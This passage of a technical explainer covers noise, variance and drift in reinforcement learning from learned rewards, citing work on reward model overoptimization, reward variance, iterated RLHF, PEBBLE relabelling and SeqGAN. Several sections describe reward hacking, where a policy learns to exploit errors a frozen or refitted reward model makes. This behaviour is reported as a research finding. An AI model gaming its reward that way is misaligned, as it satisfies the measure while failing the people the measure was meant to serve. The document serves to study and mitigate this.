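The cross term $2\,\mathbb E[(R-b)\,\varepsilon\,\|s\|^2]$ disappears because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero for every response. The last term does not contain $b$, so no baseline can reduce it. If the judge rates each response $K$ times and we average the ratings, the term shrinks to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E[\|s\|^2]/K$.

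Training a network to predict noisy rewards also averages them. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that in a small problem with a table of states, the mean of $N$ observed rewards has $1/N$ of the variance of one. They also trained four simulated robots with PPO, replacing 40 percent of the rewards with random numbers. All four did better when they learned from a network's predicted rewards than from the observed ones. The improvement ranged from 35 to 2,044 percent of the better standard method's gain over a random policy. Without added noise, using the predictions made results about 8 percent worse on average.

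A reward model trained on human comparisons averages out some of the labelers' random mistakes in the same way. The mistakes that remain become part of the network. Once its parameters are frozen, it gives the same response the same wrong reward every time. If $e(x,y)$ is the difference between the model's reward and the true one, the average update is

$$\mathbb E\big[r_\phi\,s\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[r_{\text{true}}\big]+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[e\big],$$

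and the policy learns to produce responses that the model overrates. A larger batch only makes this combined gradient more accurate.

In the toy problem, two answers are equally likely, and the clear one deserves a reward of 1 and the muddled one 0. If each reward has fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2, a single sample with the best baseline favors the muddled answer 40 percent of the time, but the average of 100 samples does so only 0.6 percent of the time. If a frozen model instead gives the clear answer 1 and the muddled answer 1.2, every sample with the best baseline favors the muddled answer, so averaging can't correct the error.

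### Why better optimisation can make reward hacking worse

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward from a flawed measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops against a frozen reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies with PPO against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

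The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the policy went on raising its proxy reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

which peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly improved on chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

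Some loss is unavoidable even when errors have nothing to do with quality. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\text{gold}\mid\text{proxy}\big]=\text{proxy}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})} .$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. But this formula never predicts a decline, so the decline that Gao and colleagues observed must come from another kind of error, such as rewarding features that correlate with quality in ordinary text but stop doing so when a policy exaggerates them.

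A less noisy gradient estimate improves the policy faster before the peak and makes it worse faster afterwards. Variance reduction therefore can't substitute for checking the policy against human judgement or some other measure that training does not use. In a small example from the tests of P3O, an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to preferences without a separate policy-gradient step, reached a slightly higher average proxy reward than P3O but had moved further from the starting model. Its answers won 49.5 percent of comparisons with P3O's when judged by the proxy reward, but only 45.4 percent when judged by GPT-4.

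Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, which in its usual form trains directly on recorded comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula fits these methods too, when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold reward.

How far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards that the true gain is at most

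$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ the KL divergence from the starting policy, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant, and the best of $n$ normally distributed rewards is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average. Moving further than $K\approx\log(pM)$ raises the risk of over-optimisation without raising this limit. The limit also grows very slowly. If 1,000 relevant responses appear in the comparisons, doubling it takes about $10^{12}$.

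In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when random choices by the simulated labeler reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so those data rule out much faster growth but do not determine the exact formula. The experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

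### Accurate rewards can still give slow training

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be of little use to a policy gradient. If it gives the clear answer 0.51 and the muddled one 0.50, the gradient is $p(1-p)\times0.01$, a hundredth of what rewards of 1 and 0 would give.

The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward among the policy's own responses to a prompt. Subtracting the mean reward and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

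$$\|g\|=\big\|\mathbb E[(R-\mathbb E[R])\,s]\big\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[\|s\|^2\big]} .$$

If the likely responses to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward, the gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even if much better responses exist. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a looser bound of this kind and found many such prompts in three of seven standard text datasets. Higher learning rates and sampling temperatures did not solve the problem, but a short phase of supervised training helped, in some datasets even when it used only 1 percent of the prompts.

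Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a limit on training speed. A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. They showed that low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives small, which prevents this. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is then at least

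$$\text{constant}\times\Big(\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}}(r_\phi(x,y))\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the starting policy. Cutting the reward variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. The constant depends on the response length and on how strongly the policy's outputs respond to its parameters. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's.

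For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, they also proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, yet fast with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but rates one excellent response far above all others. All of these theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so they leave out sampling noise.

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with ordinary sampled gradients and leave-one-out baselines, and used a strong reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own responses and comparisons from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps in the true reward without changing the order of the responses. The table shows some of these reward models, with all rewards put on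 a common scale.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

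The perfectly accurate reward with small gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one learned model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the correlation with improvement in the true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of reward variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so they don't establish that accuracy and improvement are negatively correlated in general. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall.

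A second set of experiments trained several Pythia and Llama policies with public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. Different policies did best with different reward models. One inaccurate reward model produced the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own reward, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

Reward variance and accuracy together don't fully determine how well a reward model trains a policy, because the effect of an error also depends on which responses the policy tends to give. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied a policy whose best response earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, even exact gradients moved almost all the probability to it, and training stalled there. Wrongly rating the mediocre response −1 made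 the policy move directly to the best one. Errors on responses the policy hardly ever gave made almost no difference.

Shang and colleagues also trained each of four language models with 13 reward models. Accuracy usually predicted true improvement better when they excluded errors that were probably harmless, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Why reward variance helps and gradient variance hurts

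Reward variance measures how much better some of the policy's likely responses are than others, which is what the policy has to learn. Gradient variance only makes that difference harder to detect. The toy problem connects them. Let the two rewards differ by $\Delta$, use the best baseline, and add fresh noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The gradient is $p(1-p)\Delta$, and its variance is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,p(1-p)$. The noise scale, measured in samples, is therefore

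$$\nu=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,p(1-p)}{p^2(1-p)^2\Delta^2}=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(R)=p(1-p)\Delta^2 .$$

Doubling the gap between the rewards reduces the required number of samples to a quarter. Doubling the noise's standard deviation quadruples it.

Reward variance also limits how much reward the policy can gain under a KL penalty. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and its expected reward increases with $1/\beta$ at a rate equal to the reward variance. With a strong penalty, the gain is therefore about $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\beta$. *Learning from Failures* (2026) found that measured gains over a supervised policy followed this ratio.

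### Raising reward variance on purpose

Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises the reward variance a hundredfold, but it multiplies both the gradient and its errors by 10. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this scaling did not change their results. Training the reward model on the policy's own responses is more promising. In their experiments, it doubled the reward variance compared with training on the dataset alone, but made the reward model less accurate on the dataset's responses.

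Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, instead adjust the rewards within each group of responses. They choose the new rewards that have the largest variance while keeping the same average, staying within the allowed range and not reversing the order of any responses. This moves the best responses to the top of the range and the worst to the bottom, with at most one value in between. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, four equally likely responses with rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 would get 1, 1, 0 and 0, which raises the variance from 0.035 to 0.25.

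Yang and colleagues report faster training than with standard GRPO. However, the adjustment removes the difference between 0.7 and 0.6 and stretches the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 to the full range. If the reward model ranks that last pair wrongly, the adjustment turns a small fixed error into a large one.

Other methods keep the rewards unchanged and select the training data. One generates many responses per prompt and keeps a subset with widely spread rewards, which Yang and colleagues criticise for the extra generation it needs. Others select prompts. When a response either passes or fails, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, and it is highest when $p$ is one half. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts with very high or very low success rates, or sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance. *MLLM-as-an-Annotator* (2026) trains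 a model to write questions about videos and rewards it with $4\bar r(1-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the share of the learning model's answers that are correct. If the judge is noisy, such methods need to rate the same response several times, because otherwise they may select prompts on which only the ratings vary.

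## What goes wrong when the reward is trained at the same time as the policy?

A frozen reward model makes the same errors throughout training, and a learner can average away most other noise by collecting more samples. In a reward-learning loop the reward keeps changing, so samples go out of date, and noise in the policy's behaviour also affects what the reward model learns. One round of the loop has four steps:

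1. The current policy produces behaviour, such as several answers to each prompt.
2. People, or a model standing in for them, compare some of it.
3. The developers refit the reward model with the new comparisons included.
4. The policy takes one or more gradient steps against the refitted model, which changes its behaviour in the next round.

Write $r_k$ for the reward model after its $k$th refit and $s$ for the score. For a given policy, the next refit changes the gradient by

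$$\mathbb E\big[(r_{k+1}-r_k)\,s\big].$$

If refitting the reward model adds the same number to every reward for a prompt, the expected gradient doesn't change, because the score function averages to zero under the policy. If refitting changes the gaps between the rewards of different responses, the expected gradient can change too. A reward model trained on comparisons can do both in one refit, because comparisons don't determine each prompt's offset. The shifts in offset cause problems for baselines and critics, and the changes in the gaps limit how much a learner can gain by averaging.

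### Averaging takes samples, and old samples carry the old reward

A toy model illustrates this limit. It does not describe any particular system. Suppose the true gradient is a single number that drifts by $v$ with every sample, always in the same direction, and that an estimate from one sample has variance $s^2$ (here $s$ is a standard deviation, not the score). The average of the last $N$ samples has variance $s^2/N$. Those samples are $N/2$ steps old on average, so their mean lags behind the current gradient by $vN/2$. The expected squared error is

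$$\frac{s^2}{N}+\Big(\frac{vN}{2}\Big)^2,\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad N=\Big(\frac{2s^2}{v^2}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

The table uses a drift of $v=0.01$.

| Noise per sample | Best $N$ | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=5$ | 79 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| $s=0.5$ | 17 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Averaging more samples than this makes the estimate worse. With $s=5$ and 1,000 samples, the squared error is 25, nearly all from lag. Under a fixed reward, the noisier learner could match the other one by waiting for 100 times as many samples. With a drifting reward, it would have to generate samples 100 times as fast, so that the reward drifts only a hundredth as far between samples.

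These numbers assume that the reward keeps drifting in the same direction, which might happen if each refit penalises one bad habit a little more. If each step went in a random direction instead, the reward would be easier to follow, with a best $N$ for $s=5$ of about 870 and a squared error of only 0.06.

The same trade-off appears in formal work on learners that follow a moving optimum by taking small steps. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the long-run squared error, up to a constant factor, by

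$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\mu}+\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\mu\eta}\Big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma^2$ the gradient noise, $\Delta$ the distance the optimum moves per step, and $\mu$ a lower bound on the objective's curvature. The best step size is $(2\Delta^2/\mu\sigma^2)^{1/3}$ unless that exceeds the largest stable step. With $\mu=1$, its inverse depends on noise and drift in the same way as the best $N$ in the toy model, though it is smaller by a factor of about 1.6. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proved that a well-chosen constant step size is close to the best possible in a simple Gaussian case. Over a certain range of drift, no method can reduce the worst-case error by more than a constant factor, even if it can use future observations. These theorems assume a single optimum that attracts the learner from everywhere, which neural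 network policies do not have.

Discarding each batch after one update does not completely remove the old reward's influence, because many optimisers average gradients across updates. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, the gradient from ten updates ago still has 35 percent of the weight of the newest one. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) proves that, in problems with a single optimum, this averaging makes the optimiser worse at tracking the moving optimum when drift matters more than noise. The penalty grows without limit as the momentum setting approaches 1. The paper's experiments, which included a small neural network learning from a drifting teacher, agreed with the theory.

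### Baselines, critics and normalisers lag after a refit

Suppose two equally likely answers have rewards of 1 and 0, and refitting the reward model raises both by 10. The true gradient is still 0.25. A baseline that averages the current batch's rewards moves to about 10.5 at once. A moving average that gives each new batch a weight of 1 percent reaches only 0.6 after one batch and takes about 230 to come within 1 of the new mean. After that first batch, its error of almost 10 raises the variance of the gradient estimate from zero to nearly 25. Until the baseline catches up, it is so low that every update reinforces whichever answer the policy sampled, which is called committal learning.

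| Quantity | Just after a refit |
|---|---|
| Mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt | Up to date; removes any new offset, even one that differs between prompts |
| Mean reward of the whole batch | Up to date; removes a shift common to all prompts, but not differences between prompts |
| Reward of the greedy response | Up to date, if the new model rates it |
| Moving average of past rewards | Out of date until enough new rewards arrive |
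| Running standard deviation, used to rescale rewards | Out of date; steps are too large or too small in the meantime |
| Learned critic | Out of date until it has relearned its predictions, and may bias the gradient |

The up-to-date baselines require the same version of the reward model to score all the responses they average. They also don't correct for changes in the reward differences between responses, and these changes alter the gradient itself.

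A stale critic can be more harmful than a stale baseline because errors in its predictions of later rewards can bias the gradient. Refitting the reward makes many of those predictions wrong at once. In Khodadadian's one-state example, each update of a critic with step size $\eta$ and discount factor $\gamma$ closes a fraction $\eta(1-\gamma)$ of the gap to the correct value. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, halving the gap takes about 690 updates. A larger step would shorten the delay but make the predictions noisier.

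*Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) bounds the critic's error in a more general setting. One term in the bound grows with the total change in the reward. Another accounts for the lag in a running estimate of the average reward, so a critic that depends on such an estimate lags too.

A change in the reward's scale can be enough to make a critic inaccurate. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes training a system to choose informative experiments, where the reward shrinks as less remains to be learned. Late in training, rewards were about a five-hundredth of their early size, and a critic accumulated large errors even with frequent updates. The ranking of the available experiments did not change, so the system learned from comparisons between them instead of using a critic.

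### The policy's samples train the reward model

Noise in the policy's updates also affects the next reward model, because people can only compare what the policy produces. Suppose the policy gives the clear answer with probability 0.99 and the muddled one with probability 0.01. Of 100 pairs drawn at random, only about two contain both answers. If labelers choose wrongly 10 percent of the time, the clear answer has a 19 percent chance of failing to win a majority of those two comparisons. If the policy gave each answer half the time, about 50 of the 100 pairs would contain both. A run of unlucky updates that makes the policy nearly certain therefore leaves few new comparisons that could show it was wrong, unless older ones remain in the data.

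The reward model can become unreliable in this way while the policy still performs well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran a reward-learning loop with simulated labels on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They then froze the final reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. With the number of comparisons fixed, increasing the total policy training between rounds of comparisons from 1 million to 8 million time steps improved the original policy but made the new one worse. One hypothesis is that, with 8 million steps, most of the compared clips showed good running, so the reward model learned little about how an untrained policy should improve. The effect did not appear in a smaller problem with a table of states.

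Cutler and colleagues also analysed drift that the learner itself causes. A learner that keeps training on data produced by its own decisions can approach an equilibrium, a point that is best for the data it generates. The equivalent in a reward-learning loop is a policy that does best according to a reward model trained on that policy's own behaviour. People would not necessarily prefer this policy to others, since they may never have seen the alternatives.

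### Each refit changes the reward model's errors

Comparisons determine the reward well only for behaviour similar to what people compared. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports on 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar data, especially when they started from differently pretrained networks. Policies trained on one of these models adapted closely to what it in particular scored highly, which tended to increase the disagreement between models. Refitting the reward model from a new starting point can similarly preserve its accuracy on old comparisons while changing its errors on the policy's latest responses.

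As with a frozen model, collecting more samples between two refits does not reduce these errors. If the errors were independent from one refit to the next, they would partly cancel over many refits, and no single error would last long enough for the policy to exploit it fully. The gradient would also change more between refits, because behaviour rewarded by one model could lose its reward under the next. In practice, some errors persist. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models that shared a pretrained network tended to overrate the same responses.

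Persistent errors increase the noise variance in Khodadadian's bound. If the correlation between successive errors is $\chi$ and falls off geometrically, the variance is multiplied by $(1+\chi)/(1-\chi)$. For a correlation of 0.9, that factor is 19, and the lowest error bound is about seven times higher than with independent noise.

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. In a small maze, McKinney and colleagues found that policies trained from scratch on a single learned reward often did much worse than the original policy, because the reward network gave high rewards to places with few comparisons. When the reward was the average of five networks' outputs, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so their performance didn't reveal the problem.

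Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a slow version of the loop with language models. In each of four rounds, they trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for 6,000 steps, compared its new responses on 1,000 instructions and trained a new reward model. A 7-billion-parameter model provided the preferences and the final evaluation.

Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and using only the latest comparisons did worse. Old comparisons therefore remain useful for training the reward model, even though old rewards mislead the policy, because a judgement about two responses still holds after the reward model changes. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

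Restarting the policy from the original supervised model each round was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, early reward hacking was hard to undo, the policy's answers became less varied, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. A continuous reward-learning loop also carries the policy forward, but it refits the reward much more often, which gives the policy less time to exploit each error. Wolf and colleagues did not test whether more frequent refitting is enough to prevent these problems.

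### The 2017 loop with human preferences

Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, labelling and reward fitting as parallel, asynchronous processes. They trained policies for seven Atari games with A2C and for eight simulated robots with TRPO, mostly using the standard settings for fixed rewards.

They changed only one setting, TRPO's entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for keeping actions varied. TRPO normally keeps the policy exploring by limiting how much each update can change it, but they noted that this may not be enough when the reward changes. A policy that has settled on one action no longer tries the others, so it can't learn that the new reward favours one of them. They set the bonus to 0.01, or 0.001 for a swimming robot.

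"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 1 for the simulated robots and 0.05 for the Atari games, which limited how much refitting the reward could change the size of the policy updates. The reward was the average of three networks' predictions, each normalised separately. Labelers mostly compared clips on which the networks disagreed.

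The team timed the comparisons to balance having a good reward at the start against keeping it current later. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the labelling rate had fallen by half after 2 million time steps. For the games, the team trained the reward network on 500 comparisons before the policy began to learn, to keep the policy from permanently learning bad behaviour from an untrained reward. The network then trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new behaviour had enough influence on the reward.

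Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with human labels took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. With 700 human comparisons, the robots performed almost as well as with the true reward, although training was less stable and results varied more. With 1,400 comparisons computed from the true reward, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually precedes success.

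The games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons. Policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games and did much worse on others. Of the policies trained on human labels, the one for Qbert never passed the first level, but the one for the racing game Enduro did better than A3C with the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. A simulated hopping robot also learned to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. The main results with human labels come from a single run per task, so they give little information about how reliable the method is.

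Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training removes most of the problems described above, because the reward then stays fixed. When Christiano and colleagues tried this, the policies performed poorly. The reward network had learned only part of the true reward, and the policy moved to behaviour that the comparisons did not cover. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical rallies. These tasks therefore required updating the reward during training, despite the problems that causes.

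### Reusing old behaviour with new rewards

A2C and TRPO learn from the current policy's latest samples, so after the reward model is refit, the next batch of rewards comes from the new model. However, they use each sample only briefly. According to the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this kind of learning needs many interactions and many comparisons. The A2C runs also still depended partly on old rewards, because A2C replaced all rewards beyond the next five steps with a prediction from a critic that had learned under earlier reward models.

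Off-policy methods store past behaviour in a *replay buffer* and learn from it many times. *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning* (Zhan, Tao and Cao, 2020) used such a method for its efficiency, although its reward also changed. Each stored step normally includes the reward it received at the time, which becomes outdated when the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by *relabelling* every stored step with the new reward model after each refit. This needs no further human judgement, because the buffer already contains the situations and actions that the reward model rates.

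PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), whose critic learns the value of each action from single stored steps. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three simulated running and walking robots. The method of Christiano and colleagues, updated to use PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. On a four-legged robot, relabelling alone improved PEBBLE's results considerably.

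PEBBLE also begins with a phase where the robot explores without any reward, so the overall comparison does not isolate the value of reusing data. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) therefore gave both methods the same exploration phase and the same way of choosing clips. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, with the largest gains in robotic manipulation. Both methods often did poorly when the simulated labeler made mistakes, for example in 10 percent of comparisons. Relabelling makes old rewards agree with the current reward model but does not correct that model's errors.

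Later methods kept the idea of relabelling. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds poor-quality behaviour, initially given a reward of zero, to four relabelling methods. In a test on a walking robot, leaving those zeros in place hurt performance. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the buffer should contain enough recent behaviour. It requests comparisons of clips close to the current policy's behaviour and draws half of each training batch from such behaviour, so that the reward model and the critic are both accurate where the policy now acts.

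Relabelling is less useful for REINFORCE than for SAC. Relabelling updates the old rewards, but the samples still come from an old policy, so an unbiased REINFORCE update also needs importance ratios, which can vary enormously for long texts. SAC avoids these ratios by learning a critic for individual actions. Rating every stored response again with a large reward model also takes a lot of compute. The relabelling results for robots are good evidence that stale rewards do harm, but they don't show that a language model trained with REINFORCE could reuse old responses as easily.

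### When stored rewards are not updated

Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens without relabelling. They trained teams of three agents in cooperative games with QMIX, an off-policy method whose buffer held the last 5,000 episodes. A small language model turned an operator's instructions, such as "avoid collisions", into weights for five features of the game. The weighted sum $\Phi$ of these features provided a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for progress from one state $s$ to the next state $s'$:

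$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

If $\Phi$ never changes, the terms cancel along an episode, and the extra reward does not change which policy is best. If $\Phi_t$ becomes $\Phi_{t+1}$ between two steps, the cancellation leaves a remainder of $\gamma^{t+1}\big[\Phi_t(s_{t+1})-\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big]$. If the weights change only between episodes, the terms still cancel within each episode, but the buffer mixes rewards from thousands of different weightings, so the critic has to fit inconsistent targets.

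The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over five runs. In the last column, each new set of weights was a weighted average of the language model's latest answer (20 percent) and the previous weights (80 percent).

| Game | No shaping reward | New weights every episode | Smoothed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread (cover three landmarks) | 74.4 | 15.2 | 86.7 |
| Level-Based Foraging (collect food together) | 0.1 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
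| SMAC 3m (a small battle) | 98.8 | 96.4 | 99.9 |

In Simple Spread, a shaping reward only about a twentieth the size of the main reward ruined training when its weights changed every episode. Holding the weights fixed for long phases gave 84.1 percent. But a changing reward is not always worse than none. In the foraging game, the agents almost never found any reward without help, and even constantly changing guidance solved the problem.

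The experiment did not test relabelling, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from old rewards in the buffer. One result suggests they were not the only cause. With VDN, a simpler way of combining the agents' value estimates, changing the weights every episode reduced success in Simple Spread only from 80.0 to 75.2 percent, even though the buffer was just as inconsistent. So the damage depended heavily on how the value estimates reacted.

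The success of smoothing suggests that much of the harm may have come from random variation in the language model's answers rather than from lasting changes in the weights. The weights varied both because the operator's instructions changed during training and because the model gave slightly different answers to the same instruction. At a setting of 20 percent, smoothing passes on almost 90 percent of a lasting change within ten episodes, so a buffer of 5,000 episodes still contains plenty of old rewards after every new instruction. But if the random differences between answers are independent, smoothing cuts their variance to a ninth. The results also appeared sensitive to the setting. In a trial with one run per value, 20 percent smoothing ended at 86 percent success and 10 percent smoothing at 42 percent.

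## What did adversarial training show about learning from a moving reward?

Refitting a reward model on new human comparisons should bring it closer to a fixed target, people's preferences. In *adversarial training*, the target depends on the policy. A network called the *discriminator* learns to tell the policy's output from real examples, and the policy gets more reward the more real its output looks to the discriminator. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to learn other differences, so the reward changes by design.

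Adversarial training comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. GANs first succeeded with images, where the generator can learn by differentiating through the discriminator. This doesn't work directly for text because randomly sampling words is not a differentiable step, so researchers turned to REINFORCE or to continuous approximations of text. Their work from 2016 to 2019 was the first large body of evidence on training a policy and its reward together.

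### How the reward depends on the policy

Let $D(y)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $y$ is real. Training the discriminator means maximising

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(y)\big]+\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log(1-D(y))\big],\qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad D^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)+\pi_\theta(y)} .$$

Suppose half of all real sentences are about the weather and half about sport, and the policy writes about the weather 90 percent of the time. Then $D^*$ is 0.5/1.4 = 0.36 for weather and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for sport, so the policy learns to write more about sport. If the discriminator stays fixed for too long, the policy ends up writing only about sport, a loss of variety called *mode collapse*. Refitting the discriminator then lowers $D^*$ to 0.33 for sport and raises it to 1 for weather, but a policy that never writes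 about the weather never receives that higher reward.

With small steps and frequent refits, the policy can instead settle at the right mix, where $D^*$ is 0.5 for both topics. In that case the changing reward serves an unchanging objective. Let $M(\theta)$ be the highest value that any discriminator can reach in the formula above. It is lowest when the policy matches the real data. Since $D^*$ already maximises the formula, a small change in $D^*$ has no first-order effect, and

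$$\nabla_\theta M=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log(1-D^*(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

REINFORCE with the reward $-\log(1-D^*)$ therefore lowers $M$ on average at every small step, even though the reward changes after each one. This result requires an optimal discriminator, which real training only approximates.

Other functions of $D$ also work as rewards. They all rank responses in the same order, but they differ greatly when the discriminator is almost certain.

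| Reward | Gap between $D=0.001$ and $D=0.002$ | Gap between $D=0.99$ and $D=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.001 | 2.3 |
| $\log D$ | 0.69 | 0.009 |
| $D/(1-D)$ | 0.001 | 900 |

Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's output, so $D$ is close to zero for nearly every response. Only $\log D$ then gives responses clearly different rewards, but it has no lower limit, so a few very implausible responses can dominate a batch.

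### SeqGAN and MaliGAN

Language models normally learn by *maximum likelihood*, which means making each word of a real text as probable as possible given the real words before it. When such a model writes, it continues its own words instead, and its mistakes may build up. Adversarial training was meant to avoid this mismatch, because the policy learns from text it wrote itself.

In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used REINFORCE with the discriminator $D$ as the reward. $D$ could rate only finished sentences, so to judge one word they had the policy complete the sentence several times from that point and averaged the ratings. This gives each word its own estimate of future reward, with less noise than a single completion would give, but the policy must generate many extra completions. They first trained the policy by maximum likelihood and the discriminator on that policy's output,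 then alternated between training the two.

A synthetic test used a randomly initialised network in place of real language, so the probability of each generated sequence under that network could be calculated. The average negative log-probability, where lower is better, was 9.04 for maximum likelihood and 8.74 for SeqGAN. Seventy experts also judged whether Chinese poems were written by people, given 20 real poems, 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from maximum likelihood. They judged 60 percent of the real poems to be human, compared with 54 percent of SeqGAN's and 42 percent of those from maximum likelihood.

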